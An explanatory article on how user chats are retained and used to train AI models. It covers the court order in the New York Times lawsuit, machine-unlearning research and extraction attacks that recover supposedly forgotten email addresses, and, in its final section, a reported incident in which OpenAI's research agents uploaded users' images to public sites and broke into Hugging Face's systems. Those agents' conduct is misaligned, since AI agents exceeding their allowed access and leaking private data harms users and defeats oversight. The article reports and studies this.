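Courts can also override a company's promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and publishers in the litigation wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

The order covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. It also covered API customers, except those whose agreements barred OpenAI from storing their data. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu accounts. Opting out of training did not exempt a user's chats, so someone on a free account who deleted a conversation in June 2025 had no setting that would have stopped OpenAI from keeping it.

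OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it that June. The company said it kept the preserved data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. Its duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, and Judge Wang approved ending the order in October. OpenAI went back to deleting chats within 30 days, but it kept limited data from April to September 2025 for the lawsuit and still had to preserve logs from accounts the publishers had flagged.

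In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified ChatGPT chats, and Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026. These rulings concerned evidence, not training, but they show that a chat can be kept longer than the user wants and past the company's stated retention period.

### Why a trained model is hard to correct

Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has trained on it. Nadia's chat may have shifted many parameters slightly, and later examples will have shifted many of them again, so the company can't find "her" parameters and reset them.

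The most direct solution is to retrain the model without the chat. Retraining a large model for each request costs too much. If the chat was used only in SFT, the company could restart from the model it had before that stage, which is much cheaper. It could also handle many requests in one retraining run. A company that regularly releases new models can also leave the chat out of the next one, but people can still query the old model until the company retires it.

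Approximate unlearning tries to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model. One simple method, Gradient Difference, reduces the following loss:

L = L_retain − L_forget

L_forget is the loss on the text to be removed, and L_retain is the loss on text the model should still handle well. The minus sign means that training makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text. For example, "Crohn's" would become much less likely after "Owen has". Without L_retain, the model could keep getting worse at everything, since the loss on the unwanted text has no upper limit.

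A company can also block the answer without changing the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Privacy Designed With Intelligence* describes letting people request the removal of "verifiable personal data from model outputs", which is a narrower commitment than removing the data from the model. Blocking could stop the chatbot from answering a question about Owen by name, but a filter that looks for his name would miss "the teacher in our village with Crohn's". Owen would also have to know that the model might reveal something about him before he could request removal.

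### Whether unlearning reaches the right parameters

Researchers usually test unlearning by checking that the model no longer gives the information when asked, but a model could pass that test while still storing the information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, July 2026) introduced models built to show the difference, because the researchers chose in advance which parameters would store each person's details.

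The researchers continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with documents and questions about 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the parameters available for the experiment. When a training example concerned someone in a group, the software set the gradient to zero for all parameters outside that group's 5%. This controls where the model stores what it learns, which loss masking does not do.

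The researchers then selected people whose details the trained models could give correctly. They applied unlearning methods to details from three of the groups and tried to preserve details from the other three. To measure precision, they compared the parameters that each method changed with those assigned to the three groups whose details it was meant to remove. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen parameter assigned to those groups shows stronger signs of editing than a randomly chosen parameter that isn't. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

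SimNPO scored 0.515 on email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the existing methods. It treats the information to be forgotten as an example of a bad answer. It suppressed the addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, a version of Gradient Difference that the researchers restricted to the correct parameters. OracleGrad scored higher, at 0.915, as expected given that restriction.

A low score doesn't by itself prove that the addresses were still there, since a model might lose access to a fact through changes elsewhere. Boglioni and colleagues therefore tried to recover the addresses by fine-tuning each model on questions about other invented people. They then counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten addresses the model revealed at least once in 200 attempts. Models treated with two other methods, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, revealed a large share of the addresses. Those treated with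 SimNPO revealed fewer, and those treated with OracleGrad generally revealed the fewest.

The attack matters to chatbot companies because they routinely fine-tune their models on new data. A fact that unlearning seemed to remove could return after the next update, much as the Enron addresses became easier to extract after training on unrelated questions.

The advantage of precise editing is less certain for other kinds of data, since SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted the attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's license numbers. The two methods also use different training objectives, so the difference on email addresses may not come entirely from which parts of the model they edit. The researchers also made the task easier by removing one type of detail while preserving another, because some methods performed poorly when both sets contained the same type. A real company would have to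 remove information about Owen's illness from the model while preserving general information about illness.

The larger obstacle is that there is usually no record of where a model stores a chat, and the information may be too spread out to locate. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular parameters or modules during training. For example, a company could keep what the model learns from chats in a separate module, then discard and retrain only that module when users withdraw. It would have to plan for this before training and make sure the rest of the model never learns from those chats.

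### How one person's choice affects others

Even full retraining can unexpectedly affect the people whose data remains. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues studied what happens when people join or leave a training set in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025). They mainly used GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, and inserted unique email addresses from the Enron collection into Wikipedia text. After fine-tuning the model on this text, they prompted it with 25,000 short snippets of web text and counted how many of the addresses it wrote out.

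To imitate new users agreeing to share their data, researchers trained ten models on growing sets of addresses, from 10% of the total to all of it, with each set including all the smaller ones. When sampling at random from the 40 most likely next tokens, they extracted 57 addresses from the model trained on half the total and 283, about five times as many, from the model trained on all of it.

The increase came partly from addresses that had been in the data from the start. The first 10% became easier to extract by a factor of more than seven. In 41 of 45 comparisons, adding addresses to the training data made the model reveal more of the original ones. A person's risk can therefore grow after they agree to training, because other people agree later.

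Borkar and colleagues deleted every address they had extracted and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but the same prompts now drew out others that had seemed safe. The researchers repeated the process, and after the fourth update those prompts produced no new addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses, which is closer to what happens when users opt out for their own reasons, also exposed others.

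Training the same model twice can give slightly different results, so the researchers also retrained it five times without removing anything. The models trained after removals revealed more new addresses than any of those five. The new addresses had already been unusually predictable to the original model, so it had probably come close to memorizing them.

A related experiment helps explain why the rest of the data matters. Researchers found 177 email addresses that couldn't be extracted soon after the model trained on them but could be extracted later, when it trained on similar ones. For instance, training on john.williams@example.com might help the model reproduce john.mccarthy@example.com. When the researchers removed the later text that shared parts of those names and repeated that stretch of training, all but 10 of the addresses stopped appearing.

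Removal protected the people who left, and repeated removal eventually stopped the leaks that the researchers could find, so these results don't show that honoring an opt-out makes a model more dangerous overall. The test used only one kind of personal data. The models also learned to predict all of the text, so the effect may be smaller when a company masks user turns. A company that removes a batch of users' chats should still repeat its leakage tests for the remaining users, with prompts it hasn't tried before.

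### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, often with access to software and the internet. The agents were working in OpenAI's research environment, where they had access to data for training and testing models, and sent some of it to outside services. "This is not an appropriate use of this data," the company said in a statement quoted in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

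OpenAI counted 53 cases. The links weren't publicly listed, but anyone who had one could presumably open the image. By the time of the disclosure, hosting companies had taken down most of the images and OpenAI was trying to have the others removed. The leaks happened before August, when OpenAI tightened security in its research environment after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

News reports disagree about whether the users had given permission. Geo News' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted user images online in error* (2026), an AFP story, says they had "authorised" the use of their data. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says they had "agreed". Mills (2026) is more precise, writing in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* that the data was eligible for training because the users "had not opted out",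 which matches ChatGPT's default setting. Eligibility doesn't show that any of these users saw the setting and decided to leave it on, though some may have. Business accounts were excluded unless an administrator had opted in.

OpenAI had tried to de-identify the data by removing account details, then using a version of Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers. This confirms that OpenAI uses a version of the tool on consumers' data before training. The public version works on text, though, and removing a name from a message doesn't remove a face from an attached photograph. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the process might leave some personal information behind, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*.

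It is unclear how much harm the leak did. OpenAI declined to tell Reuters whether the images showed real people or were AI-generated, or when the agents had posted them. The Brussels Times notes that the 53 cases might be 53 images or 53 users with several images each. Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it can't link the images to accounts, so it can't warn the people affected. A user could report their own photograph, but only if they came across an unlisted link to it.

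Deleting the original chat might not have helped either, because OpenAI's promise to delete chats doesn't cover copies the company has already de-identified. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether any of the 53 cases involved a deleted chat.

The agents sent out the images themselves, so nobody had to extract anything from a model's parameters. Response-only loss could not have prevented this, because the company still keeps users' messages and attachments in the training set as context. Differential privacy could not have prevented it either, because it doesn't control who can open the training files. Keeping fewer images, separating agents from private data, and blocking uploads to outside sites would have protected users better. A user who opted out before the company built the training set would have kept their image out of it, unless an exception applied.
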